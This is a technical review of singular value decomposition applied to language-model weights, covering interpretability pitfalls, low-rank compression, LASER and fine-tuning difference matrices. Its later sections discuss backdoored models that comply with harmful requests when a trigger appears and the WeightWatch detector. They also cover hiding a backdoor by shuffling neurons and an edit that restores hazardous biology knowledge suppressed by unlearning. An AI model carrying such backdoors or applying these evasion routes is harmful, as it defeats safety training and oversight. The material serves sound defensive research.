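Comparing the singular vectors of two matrices can mislead when there is a nonlinear function between them, even if each decomposition is correct. For example, an MLP computes the absolute value of x if it has two ReLU neurons, one receiving x and the other −x, and outputs the sum of their activations. The input matrix has one singular direction, which writes the pattern (1, −1) across the neurons, while the output matrix reads the pattern (1, 1). These patterns are perpendicular, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that x has no effect on the output.

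A mechanism can also extend over several attention heads, as Bushnaq and colleagues found for attention to the previous token in the second layer of their model. Several heads in that layer attend strongly to recent tokens, and a single part of the query weights and a single part of the key weights, each active on more than 96% of tokens, produce this behavior across the heads. Someone searching head by head would identify just one of them as the previous-token head, because it places about 60% of its attention on that token.

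Both parts have weight in every head, but this is weak evidence because the method lets each part span all heads from the start. Deletion gives better evidence. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query part had no visible effect. The heads seem to read largely different information from these tokens. Decomposing each head separately would therefore give several partial copies of one attention rule. An SVD of all the heads' query weights stacked together could in principle find a shared direction, but would still be subject to the other conditions.

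Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but for many of these verbs the model's output does not depend on it. It matters mainly after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is", where it interacts with key parts that respond to those words. The query direction alone does not show this dependence on the preceding word.

SVD can also be applied to a model's whole computation instead of a single weight matrix. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, runs a model on one text and then fixes the attention weights, the MLP gate values and the values that normalization divides by. This makes the computation linear, so the model's final vector is a sum of terms, one per input token, each a matrix times that token's embedding. The sum reproduces the original output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, and SVD can be applied to each matrix.

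These matrices put most of their gain in very few directions. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading singular vectors in the later layers of Qwen 3 14B correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and the model's prediction, "only". In three pilot examples, Golden used a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" to alter how other models processed unrelated texts, and those models then mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in their continuations.

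The tiny error doesn't show that the singular vectors are meaningful, because many different matrices map a given input exactly to a given output, and each has its own singular vectors. The matrix also describes how the model would respond to many directions that the token's embedding doesn't contain, so it has the same problem of unused inputs. Because the method holds attention fixed, it doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. In the absolute-value example, the method gives a gain of 1 at x = 3 and −1 at x = −3, so one would need to compare several inputs to find out what the MLP computes.

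That comparison takes a lot of computation because every input requires a new calculation. For eight tokens, computing the full matrices takes about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and about 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B on one with 40 gigabytes. An approximate version finds the top 16 singular vectors for texts of up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B. Golden used 80 gigabytes to reach just over 400 tokens, but computed only the top singular vector for each token.

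## How much of a weight matrix can be removed, and what is lost?

An SVD is useful for compression if a few of its terms reproduce most of the matrix's effect, even if those terms don't match mechanisms. A matrix with m rows and n columns has mn entries, and its two factors at rank r have r(m + n), so truncation saves memory only if r is below mn/(m + n). For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, this means removing more than half of the singular values.

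### How close trained weights are to low rank

*Q-First* (Fan, 2026) measured the stable rank of the attention matrices in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. For comparison, it also measured an untrained model of the same shape and one trained on only 372 million tokens.

| Stable rank | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 351 | 259 | 258 |
| Trained on 372 million tokens | 43 | 30 | 56 |
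| Official release | 48 | 44 | 146 |

The Marchenko-Pastur law predicts the untrained values. Its upper edge gives a stable rank of mn/(√m + √n)², which is 256 for the 1024 × 1024 key and value matrices and 351 for the 2048 × 1024 query matrix. A square matrix can therefore have a stable rank of a quarter of its full rank without any training, but the much lower values after training are a sign of learning.

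A model can need many more directions than the stable rank of its weight matrices. Fan tested a stable rank of 48 by truncating the query and key matrices to rank 48, which raised the model's loss by 1.92 bits per byte of text, compared with a total loss of about 0.9 for the intact model. The same truncation of the value matrices raised the loss by 4.62 bits, and keeping 512 directions in the query and key matrices still raised it by 0.15.

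Stable rank is a poor guide here because of an inequality in Xu's study of compression. Keeping k terms of a matrix with stable rank ρ loses at least a fraction 1 − k/ρ of its squared norm. This guarantees a large error when the stable rank is high, but doesn't guarantee a small error when it is low. With k at 48 and ρ at 47.6, the lower bound is negative, so it doesn't constrain the error.

The spectrum has a long tail. Fan found that the query and key matrices need 918 of 1024 directions to hold 99% of their squared norm. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, a random matrix with the query matrix's shape would need about 950, and one with the key matrix's shape about 790. Training has added a few very large singular values without thinning out the rest, and by the 99% measure these matrices are about as far from low rank as random matrices of the same shapes.

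Value matrices are harder to compress than query and key matrices in other models too. *Layer-wise dynamic rank for compressing large language models* (2025) grouped the layers of LLaMA-7B in pairs and estimated effective ranks on Wikipedia text. The effective ranks of the value matrices often exceeded 1000, far above those of the query and key matrices. *ARA* (2025) learns how many directions to keep in each matrix. In LLaMA2-7B, it compressed the query and key matrices most and often left the value, gate and MLP output matrices uncompressed. In Qwen3-8B, the value matrix and the MLP input and output matrices seemed to matter most. The differences between matrices are large enough that *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* (2024) sorts a model's matrices into two groups and compresses mainly those that are close to low rank.

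How attention uses these matrices may explain part of this. An error in a token's value vector changes the head's output in proportion to that token's attention weight, and the weights add up to one. Fan shows that a small error in the score of token j changes the output by that error times Aⱼ(vⱼ − o), where Aⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ the value vector and o the head's output. This factor is near zero when the head ignores token j, and also when it attends almost only to token j, because o is then nearly equal to vⱼ.

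*Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* found that effective rank dropped in the last few layers of eleven GPT-2-style models trained on different languages and kinds of text. The drop was largest in the attention output and MLP output matrices, whose overall magnitude grew almost linearly with depth.

### Why truncation should take the inputs into account

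Yu and Wu reported in 2023 that a transformer's activations, the vectors its layers compute, are closer to low rank than its weights. *Lillama* (2024) independently confirms this, and *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports the same pattern in mainstream large language models. Attention queries and keys are examples of such activations, and *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their singular values fall off quickly on Wikipedia text in Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of Llama 3 8B.

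High-rank weights can produce nearly low-rank outputs because the outputs also depend on the inputs. The 2 × 2 identity matrix has two singular values of 1, so any rank-one approximation loses at least half of its squared norm. But if the inputs vary ten times as far along (1, 0) as along (0, 1), a rank-one matrix that keeps only the (1, 0) direction reproduces about 99% of the squared norm of the outputs.

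The compression method in *SVD-LLM* (2024) finds the best low-rank matrix for given inputs. It runs some sample text through the model and stores a layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X. It then looks for the matrix W′ of rank r that minimizes the output error ‖WX − W′X‖, where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. The solution takes four steps:

1. Write XXᵀ as SSᵀ, where S is a square, invertible matrix.
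2. For any matrix A, ‖AX‖² is the trace of AXXᵀAᵀ. This equals the trace of ASSᵀAᵀ, so ‖AX‖ = ‖AS‖.
3. Setting A = W − W′ turns the output error into ‖WS − W′S‖.
4. By the Eckart-Young theorem, the best choice of W′S is the truncated SVD of WS. Multiplying it by S⁻¹ gives W′.

This procedure is called whitening because the components of S⁻¹X are uncorrelated and equal in size. As *DipSVD* (2025) also derives, dropping one singular value of WS causes an output error equal to that value, and dropping several causes an error equal to the square root of the sum of their squares.

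When inputs to the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) are ten times as large along (1, −1) as along (1, 1), plain truncation to rank one loses 92% of the squared output. The singular values of WS are then 22.4 for (1, −1) and 6.71 for (1, 1), so whitened truncation keeps the (1, −1) direction and loses 8%.

Whitening directly uses what Yu and Wu observed. The output singular vectors of WS are the eigenvectors of WSSᵀWᵀ, which equals (WX)(WX)ᵀ, so they are the directions along which the layer's outputs are largest. The best W′ projects the output of W onto the top r of these directions. If the outputs are nearly low-rank, the error is small even when W has full rank.

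An earlier method, ASVD, rescales each input coordinate by its typical size before the decomposition. This ignores correlations between coordinates, so the singular values of the rescaled matrix do not equal the output error. More recent methods build on whitening. *SVD-LLM V2* (2025) starts by noting that existing methods still have high truncation loss in practice. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) adds a correction for the discarded terms and can also reselect which terms to discard.

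Whitening minimizes each layer's error, not the whole model's, and the savings on ordinary models can be modest. Andriianov and colleagues compared several compression methods on their own language models, and SVD-LLM gave the lowest loss. But it could shrink a 500-million-parameter model only 1.14-fold before the loss rose by more than 4%, and the compressed model ran 1.01 times as fast. A model trained with their penalty on small singular values shrank 1.89-fold within the same limit and ran 1.18 times as fast.

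The model ran faster only when it processed many texts at once, because two small multiplications replace each large one. The token embeddings and the output layer could not be truncated, since reducing them even to their effective rank sharply lowered quality. Adding the penalty only in a short fine-tuning stage gave considerably higher loss at the same rank.

The damage is hard to predict from the spectrum alone. In Xu's data, the best formula for predicting accuracy loss had a cross-validated correlation with the measured loss of 0.28 for plain truncation and 0.67 for SVD-LLM. Both figures are probably optimistic, since Xu selected the formulas from about 60 candidates using only 48 to 60 data points per method.

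Models can be compressed much further when their inputs vary less than text does. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) proves that low-rank inputs lead to low-rank attention matrices, while high-rank inputs, such as embedded text, lead to attention matrices that cannot be compressed. A compressed version of Chronos, a time-series forecasting model, used 81.4% less memory and 65.4% less time with no loss of accuracy.

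### LASER: removing most of one matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found in *The Truth is in There* that removing most of a single matrix can make a language model more accurate. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), replaces one matrix with its truncated SVD without further training. Its three settings are the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the full rank to keep. For each task, they try many combinations of settings on 20% of a labelled dataset, pick the most accurate, and measure its accuracy on the other 80%.

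The most detailed experiment used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and CounterFact, a set of prompts about facts such as a person's mother tongue. Sharma and colleagues truncated each type of matrix in each layer. Deep cuts to the attention matrices did little harm to performance but improved it little. Cuts to the MLP matrices hurt performance in early layers and improved it from around layer 20 of 28, most clearly in the MLP input matrix. For the other tasks, they searched only the two MLP matrices in every layer, keeping between 90% and 1% of the rank, which amounts to several hundred candidates for GPT-J.

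The best single change for CounterFact kept about 40 of the 4096 directions (1%) in the last layer's MLP input matrix and raised GPT-J's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. Cutting several layers by different amounts raised it to 29.2%. Among questions that GPT-J already answered correctly, the share it got right in every paraphrase rose by about 25 percentage points. The single-matrix cut kept far fewer directions than the matrix's effective rank, so many of the directions it removed were not negligible.

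Sharma and colleagues ran the search on eight tasks with GPT-J, Meta's Llama 2 7B and RoBERTa, a smaller model that fills in missing words. In GPT-J, the best change was always to an MLP input matrix, but the layer varied by task. The table counts layers from zero.

| Task | GPT-J accuracy before → after (%) | Layer cut in GPT-J (rank kept) | Llama 2 accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
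| CounterFact: complete a fact | 13.1 → 24.0 | 27 (1%) | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| WikidataQA: complete a fact | 51.8 → 65.9 | 27 (1%) | 59.5 → 62.0 |
| HotPotQA: answer an open question | 19.6 → 19.5 | 27 (10%) | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| FEVER: is a claim true? | 50.2 → 56.2 | 24 (1%) | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| TruthfulQA: is an answer true? | 54.9 → 55.6 | 7 (80%) | 50.5 → 56.2 |
| Epistemic reasoning: does one sentence follow from another? | 37.1 → 38.3 | 26 (1%) | 44.8 → 63.4 |
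| Biographies: name the gender | 70.9 → 97.5 | 14 (1%) | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| Biographies: name the profession | 75.6 → 82.1 | 18 (1%) | 85.0 → 86.7 |

RoBERTa gained 3.3 points on average. Outside language tasks, a small transformer trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban solved 53% of its puzzles with LASER, up from 50.7% without it.

### Rare facts and common words

GPT-J was trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, so Sharma and colleagues could count the training texts that mention both the subject and the answer of each CounterFact question. LASER improved accuracy most on facts with few such texts. This fits the idea that LASER uncovers weakly learned facts, although common facts also had less room to improve because the model already knew more of them.

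The researchers then looked at questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after the cut. Before the cut, it had mostly answered them with very common words such as "the", "a" and "of". To see what the deleted part contributed, they did the reverse of LASER and kept only the terms with small singular values. The model then produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language for someone's mother tongue. As they added back terms with larger singular values, its answers shifted towards common words.

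Sharma and colleagues suggest that the matrix encodes several conflicting answers, which combine into a generic one. On this view, the terms with small singular values are noise that hides a stored fact.

Two of their other results suggest that the SVD is not essential to the effect. Setting the smallest entries of late MLP matrices to zero, without any decomposition, improved CounterFact accuracy by a similar amount. Removing a late MLP matrix was also sometimes better than leaving it intact, though not as good as truncating it. Much of the gain may therefore come from weakening the whole layer rather than from separating signal from noise within its spectrum.

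Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) argue in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* that MLP layers learn which words commonly follow which, such as "the" after "in", while attention layers work out answers from the context. On this account, the two can favour different next words, so weakening an MLP makes the answer from context more likely.

They tested this in a small two-layer transformer. Each training sequence contained a trigger character, followed half the time by a target that varied between sequences and half the time by a fixed "noise" character. The model could find the target only by looking back through the sequence, but could learn to predict the noise character from the trigger alone. After training, it predicted the noise character about half the time, matching the training data. When they removed the second MLP, it predicted the correct target with a probability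 of about 0.98. The attention layer had learned to look only at the targets.

The theory behind this concerns the first steps of training. Chen and colleagues analyze a simplified model with one linear MLP layer and one attention layer. They prove that the MLP can learn the noise association from a number of examples that barely depends on vocabulary size, while the attention layer's value matrix needs a number roughly proportional to vocabulary size. The MLP therefore learns the common word first, and the attention layer then gets a stronger training signal for finding the targets.

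In a model without an MLP, one matrix has to store both kinds of association. For a simplified case with two possible targets, Chen and colleagues prove that the noise association ends up in the direction with the smaller singular value. Truncating the matrix to rank one then removes the noise association and leaves the correct answers, even though the model was trained on noisy data. The proof does not cover MLP matrices in large models, so it is still unclear why common-word associations would have small singular values there.

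Given "Madrid is located in", the intact Pythia-1B assigned a probability of 0.50 to "the" and 0.08 to "Spain". After LASER, the probabilities were 0.03 and 0.30. As expected, "the" became likely early in training, after about 10 steps, whereas the model began to solve indirect object identification only after about 2000.

This account explains the common words better than the idea of general noise does. It also predicts that the cuts will make the model worse at predicting some text, because "the" is often the right word to follow "in". With LASER, GPT-J's perplexity on text from the Pile did rise, from 4.8 to 5.0 after cuts to MLP input matrices and to 4.9 after cuts to MLP output matrices. The rise is small because the change affects only one layer, but it applies to all text, while the benefit is limited to certain questions. The account doesn't explain why the small terms alone often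 gave a wrong answer of the right kind, so both explanations may be partly correct.

### How much of the gain is recovered knowledge?

The intact Pythia-1B continued "Madrid is located in" with "the north of Spain", so "the" was not a wrong prediction, and the model could already produce the right country. Chen and colleagues also note that the intact model predicted "Spain" directly when given a better prompt, "Madrid is located in the country of". Some of the apparent gain in knowledge is therefore a change in how the model phrases its answer.

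The scoring on CounterFact makes this more likely. GPT-J had to answer in a single token, so any answer that began with "the" counted as wrong. Llama 2 could write up to ten tokens and gained only 2 points, compared with 11 for GPT-J. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, and RoBERTa also gained only 2 points despite being limited to a single token. WikidataQA is better evidence of recovered facts, because GPT-J could write up to ten tokens there and still gained 14 points.

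Some gains on tasks with two possible answers may come from switching to the more common answer rather than from knowledge. On epistemic reasoning, RoBERTa and GPT-J both started at 37.1%, as would be expected if they always gave the less common answer. Always giving the more common one would score 62.9%, and Llama 2 reached 63.4% after LASER. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2 rose to 56.2%, the same score RoBERTa had with and without LASER. By contrast, the 97.5% score on the gender task requires the model to distinguish between the biographies.

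In several cases, accuracy rose while the loss on the correct answers got worse. For GPT-J on the gender task, the loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20. The cut made the correct label more likely than the incorrect one, but made both less likely.

LASER also needs labels to choose its settings. Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy on separate examples, so the gains are not an artefact of picking the best of several hundred candidates. But the best layer for GPT-J ranged from 7 to 27 depending on the task, so no single cut improves the model in general. The CounterFact search used about 13,000 labelled examples. A fair comparison would use the same labels for fine-tuning or for finding a better prompt.

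### Cheaper searches and newer models

*Compress to Impress* makes the LASER search much faster. It uses 100 examples to compute G, the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight matrix. The gradient for a singular value is uᵀGv, where u and v are its left and right singular vectors. The method scores each matrix based on the gradients of its 20 smallest singular values and searches only the matrices with the best scores.

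The scoring rule in *Compress to Impress* is puzzling because it treats a negative gradient as a reason to remove a term, but by the usual convention a negative gradient means that increasing the singular value would lower the loss. Either the gradients have the opposite sign in practice or the ranking works for some other reason. The ranking does not always find the best matrix. On the gender task, GPT-J reached 81.0% with the ranking and 97.5% with the full search.

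The method can also split a matrix into as many as 16 blocks of consecutive rows and truncate each block separately, because different groups of rows may have different low-rank structure. The largest reported gain over LASER was 24.6 points on epistemic reasoning, where GPT-J scored 62.9%, compared with 38.3% under LASER. Always giving the more common answer would also score exactly 62.9%, so the last column below leaves this task out.

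| Search on GPT-J | Speed relative to LASER | Mean gain, eight tasks (points) | Mean gain without epistemic reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASER | 1 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| LASER, candidates tested on 100 examples | 29 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Gradient ranking, 100 examples | 87 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Gradient ranking and row blocks, 100 examples | 52 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| Row blocks, full search | about 0.2 | 11.9 | 9.9 |

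Without the doubtful task, row blocks add less than a point to the full search, and the fast methods no longer match LASER. Testing the candidates on fewer examples keeps most of the gain and is 29 times as fast. The pattern is similar but smaller for RoBERTa, where LASER gains 3.3 points on average and the fast method with row blocks gains 2.9.

Other variants replace the SVD with decompositions of several matrices at once. *TensorLLM* (2025) compresses the attention weights this way and reports higher accuracy for three models on four reasoning datasets, with attention weights up to 247 times smaller. This suggests that compression can improve accuracy outside MLP layers too. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a tensor version of LASER with the original. The tensor version was 0.4 points better when it changed one MLP matrix and 0.4 points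 worse when it changed both, so neither has a clear advantage.

GPT-J and RoBERTa are old models that follow instructions poorly. Chen and colleagues tested LASER on newer ones using GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and varied the number of solved examples in the prompt:

| Accuracy before → after LASER (%) | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
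| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

LASER helped all three models when the prompt had one or two examples and hurt all three when it had four or eight. Only Phi-3 with a single example gained more than about 2 points. When there are few examples to show a model what kind of answer to give, LASER seems to partly replace them. With the usual eight, it only removes something useful. These models date from 2024, and the effect may be even weaker in newer models that depend less on examples in the prompt.

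### What large and small singular values hold

LASER raises GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact by keeping only the top 1% of an MLP matrix, but removing the matrix entirely can also raise accuracy. Many of the recovered answers must therefore reach the output through the residual stream from earlier layers. Truncation works better than removal, so the top directions contribute something, but LASER's success does not show that they store GPT-J's facts, most of which may be stored elsewhere.

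The small singular values also carry useful information. On their own, they can produce an answer of the right kind, and removing them makes ordinary text harder to predict. Fan's cuts to the query and key matrices did far more damage than LASER because they affected every layer and every kind of text. Deleting small singular values after fine-tuning can also do considerable harm. Whether a singular value helps therefore depends on its size, the matrix, the layer and the task.

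*Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* tests whether singular values are useful without their directions. GPT-2-style models started training from random matrices adjusted to imitate the size and spectrum of pretrained weights. If the spectrum itself carried useful knowledge, these models should have had a head start. After 90,000 steps, the model with both size and spectrum adjusted had a perplexity of 22.24, compared with 21.68 for an ordinary random start. The imitated spectrum showed no advantage, though each figure comes from a single run and the small difference may be due to chance.

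## What do the singular vectors of a fine-tuning change reveal?

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller dataset, for example to make it follow instructions. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives a difference matrix ΔW for each layer. This cancels out the random starting weights and the changes from pretraining, so the SVD of ΔW ranks directions by how much fine-tuning changed them.

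The change from fine-tuning can be invisible in a matrix's spectrum unless the pretrained weights are subtracted first. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) describes a comparison by Biderman and colleagues in which a fully fine-tuned matrix had much the same spectrum as the pretrained matrix with Gaussian noise added.

### When the change has low rank

Each training example changes a matrix only along the input it supplies to that matrix. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out in *Watch the Weights* that training on a single input therefore gives a total change of rank one, however many steps it takes. Training on many similar inputs should change the matrix mostly along a few directions. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to save memory, forces the change to have low rank by writing it as a product of two thin matrices.

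Ordinary fine-tuning can also produce a low-rank change if the task is narrow. In *Behemoth* (2026), a small model with matrices of rank 256 learned a single edited fact, and fewer than 40 directions captured 95% of the change. Training only some of the layers reduced this number, in some cases tenfold, so the rank of a change depends on both what the model learned and how it was trained.

Broader training produces changes with much higher ranks. When Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa for *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, the changes consistently had an effective rank above 400, compared with about 620 for a random 768 × 768 matrix. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning typically left at least 70% of the weights unchanged, yet the changes had over 99% of the highest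 possible rank. A matrix that is mostly zeros can still have full rank, as the identity matrix does.

Other researchers describe changes from reinforcement learning as low-rank. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this partly to training on text the model itself produced. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found one large singular value followed by many smaller ones that decline slowly. The component with the largest singular value produced most of the improvement in reasoning, although it did not hold most of the change's squared norm.

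The disagreement is largely about what to count. For example, a 1000 × 1000 change could consist of one rank-one term with gain 1 plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.001 in each entry. This change has rank 1000, and it takes about 390 directions to capture 90% of its squared norm, but its largest singular value is 1.00 and the next is only 0.06. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* reports the same pattern in real models, where the changes are nearly full rank but far more concentrated in the top directions than noise would be.

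The top singular directions can still leave out part of the change that improves performance. *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (2026) fine-tuned an image segmentation model and then rebuilt the changes to its attention matrices at lower rank. Performance improved as the rank rose but stayed below that of the fully fine-tuned model.

### Watching for backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a made-up word. In the models that Zhong and Raghunathan studied, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Methods that search for unusual activations usually need examples containing the trigger, which someone who downloads the model does not have. Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, takes its directions from the weights instead:

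1. In each layer, subtract the base model's attention output matrix and MLP output matrix from the fine-tuned ones. Both matrices write to the residual stream.
2. Keep the top 20 left singular vectors of each difference, which gives 40 residual-stream directions per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the residual stream at any token.
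4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside a recorded range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

The method keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, and ignores the last three layers.

The false-alarm rate falls as the method processes more conversations. If n conversations come from the same source, the latest one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given range and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. Llama 2 7B has 29 monitored layers and so 2,320 ranges, which puts the limit at about 10% after 45,000 conversations. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because the same unusual conversations fall outside many ranges and because of the 0.01 margin.

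| Fine-tuning method | Trigger | Flagged after the prompt (%) | Flagged after the answer (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100 | 100 | 0.4 |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100 | 100 | 0.4 |
| LoRA | Any of several words | 27 | 67 | 0.2 |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100 | 100 | 0.4 |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97 | 100 | 0.2 |
| All weights | One word | 100 | 100 | 0.6 |
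| All weights | Two words together | 100 | 100 | 0.6 |
| All weights | Either of two words | 93 | 93 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | One phrase | 99.7 | 99.8 | 0.7 |

The paper's headline range of 93% to 100% excludes the weak LoRA result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal range. When they repeated the training with rarer words, the method flagged 53% of prompts and 70% of answers, so common words are at most part of the explanation.

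The backdoors in the models trained on all weights were also easier targets because half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger, so the backdoor made up much of what each model learned. An attacker could instead mix a few such examples into a large, harmless dataset. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes an earlier detector that translates the top singular vector of a LoRA change into words. The backdoor's output appeared among the top words mainly when a larger share of the training data was poisoned.

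The individual directions do add some information. On the five models trained by reinforcement learning, Zhong and Raghunathan tried a simpler test, which flags the inputs whose activations differ most in overall size between the base and fine-tuned models. Depending on the model, it flagged 12% to 97% of triggered prompts, but also 39% to 85% of harmful prompts without a trigger. Safety training and the backdoor both change the activations, and a measure of overall size cannot distinguish the two changes.

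The method also needed the base model to work reliably. Decomposing the fine-tuned weights themselves, instead of their change from the base model, caught every triggered prompt in two of the five models but only 6%, 7% and 41% in the others, even with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

### Unlearned topics and public models

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge or abilities. Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether the same directions respond to questions about the removed topics. The directions flagged 91% of answers about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of answers to harmful requests in a model with a safety method called circuit breakers. The rate was only 36% in Zephyr-RMU, which had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking. False alarm rates ranged from 0.7% to 1.8%.

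They then removed the flagged directions from the residual stream while the models ran. Unlearning had lowered Zephyr-RMU's score on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and the edit raised it to 56.2%. Reaching that score required tighter ranges, which raised the false alarm rate to 8.5%. In the circuit-breaker model, supplying the start of a compliant answer never worked as an attack by itself, but it worked 82% of the time with the edit. The unlearning in these two models had therefore suppressed abilities without erasing them. The edit was less successful on the Harry Potter model, which credited the books to the wrong author in one edited answer.

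To audit public models, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, a language model summarized the conversations with the most extreme cosine similarities. The summaries mentioned emojis for 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The number of emoji-related directions was highest for Qwen, the heaviest user, but did not predict the large gap between OLMo and Llama.

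OLMo's training data are public, so the audit's results can be checked more directly. Requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the examples and appeared in the summaries of three directions, while political content made up 2% to 4% and appeared in none. A topic's absence from the summaries is therefore weak evidence about what a model was trained on. The audit also cannot find a backdoor unless its trigger occurs in the conversations.

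### Hiding a change

An attacker can obscure the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights by reordering neurons, which doesn't change what the model does. Suppose an MLP output matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the layer's two neurons, along with their input weights, exchanges the columns. The MLP still computes the same function, but the difference from the base matrix has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1) and a singular value of 2. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) extends WeightWatch by also interpreting the right singular vectors as patterns of hidden units. It notes that shuffling neurons this way makes ΔW large in every direction and can hide the real change.

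Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the unusually large difference would reveal the shuffle. This would show that someone had tampered with the model but would not identify the backdoor. Because fine-tuning usually moves each neuron only slightly, matching neurons to their closest counterparts in the base model would probably undo a simple shuffle. For attention, comparing OV matrices would be safer than comparing output matrices alone.

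*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tries to recover the trigger itself, using clean fine-tunes of the same base model as a baseline. This baseline should help separate changes caused by the backdoor from those that any fine-tuning causes.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with those of the base matrix. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the base matrix is below a threshold, such as 0.5. To count intruders, they usually checked the ten vectors with the largest singular values in each fine-tuned matrix and added up the counts over the whole model.

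An intruder is a mixture of many old vectors, so it still lies in the space they span. A vector spread evenly over 768 perpendicular directions has a cosine of about 0.04 with each. Near-equal singular values can also mix old vectors, but a mixture of up to four always has a cosine of at least 0.5 with one of them, so a tie between two or three singular values cannot produce a false intruder at a threshold of 0.5.

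Models fine-tuned with LoRA had many intruders, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none among their top ten singular vectors. In RoBERTa, intruders appeared consistently at LoRA ranks up to 16, and in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to at least 256. A Llama 2 model trained on mathematics at rank 2048 had none. The difference seems to come from concentrating the change in a few directions. Adding a strong term along a random direction to a matrix also creates an intruder, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to each existing singular vector.

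In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) predict how strong an added term must be, relative to each layer's existing spectrum, to produce an intruder. A planted term must similarly exceed a threshold to leave the bulk of a random matrix. Across 18 LoRA adapters in several kinds of model, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of layers. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many directions that it stays far below the threshold everywhere.

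Intruders matter because they go with forgetting, which Shuttleworth and colleagues measured in RoBERTa as a rise in loss on text like its pretraining data. Across learning rates and training lengths, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97. In Llama 2, where they measured forgetting on unrelated tasks, it was 0.59. A higher learning rate or longer training could cause both, so they also intervened directly by shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix. Halving its singular value had these effects, shown as percentage changes:

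| Model and task | LoRA rank | Task accuracy (%) | Forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, does one sentence imply another? | 1 | −2.7 | −13.7 |
| RoBERTa, does one sentence imply another? | 8 | −0.6 | −19.8 |
| RoBERTa, are two questions duplicates? | 8 | −0.6 | −45.0 |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 16 | −6.6 | −40.4 |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 256 | +1.8 | −25.2 |
| Llama 2, code | 16 | −0.6 | −24.4 |
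| Llama 2, code | 64 | −3.3 | −8.3 |

In RoBERTa, shrinking a neighbouring vector from pretraining made forgetting worse, so the benefit is specific to shrinking intruders. But intruders also contribute to accuracy. Cutting them to a tenth of their strength lowered accuracy by 18.7% in the first case in the table.

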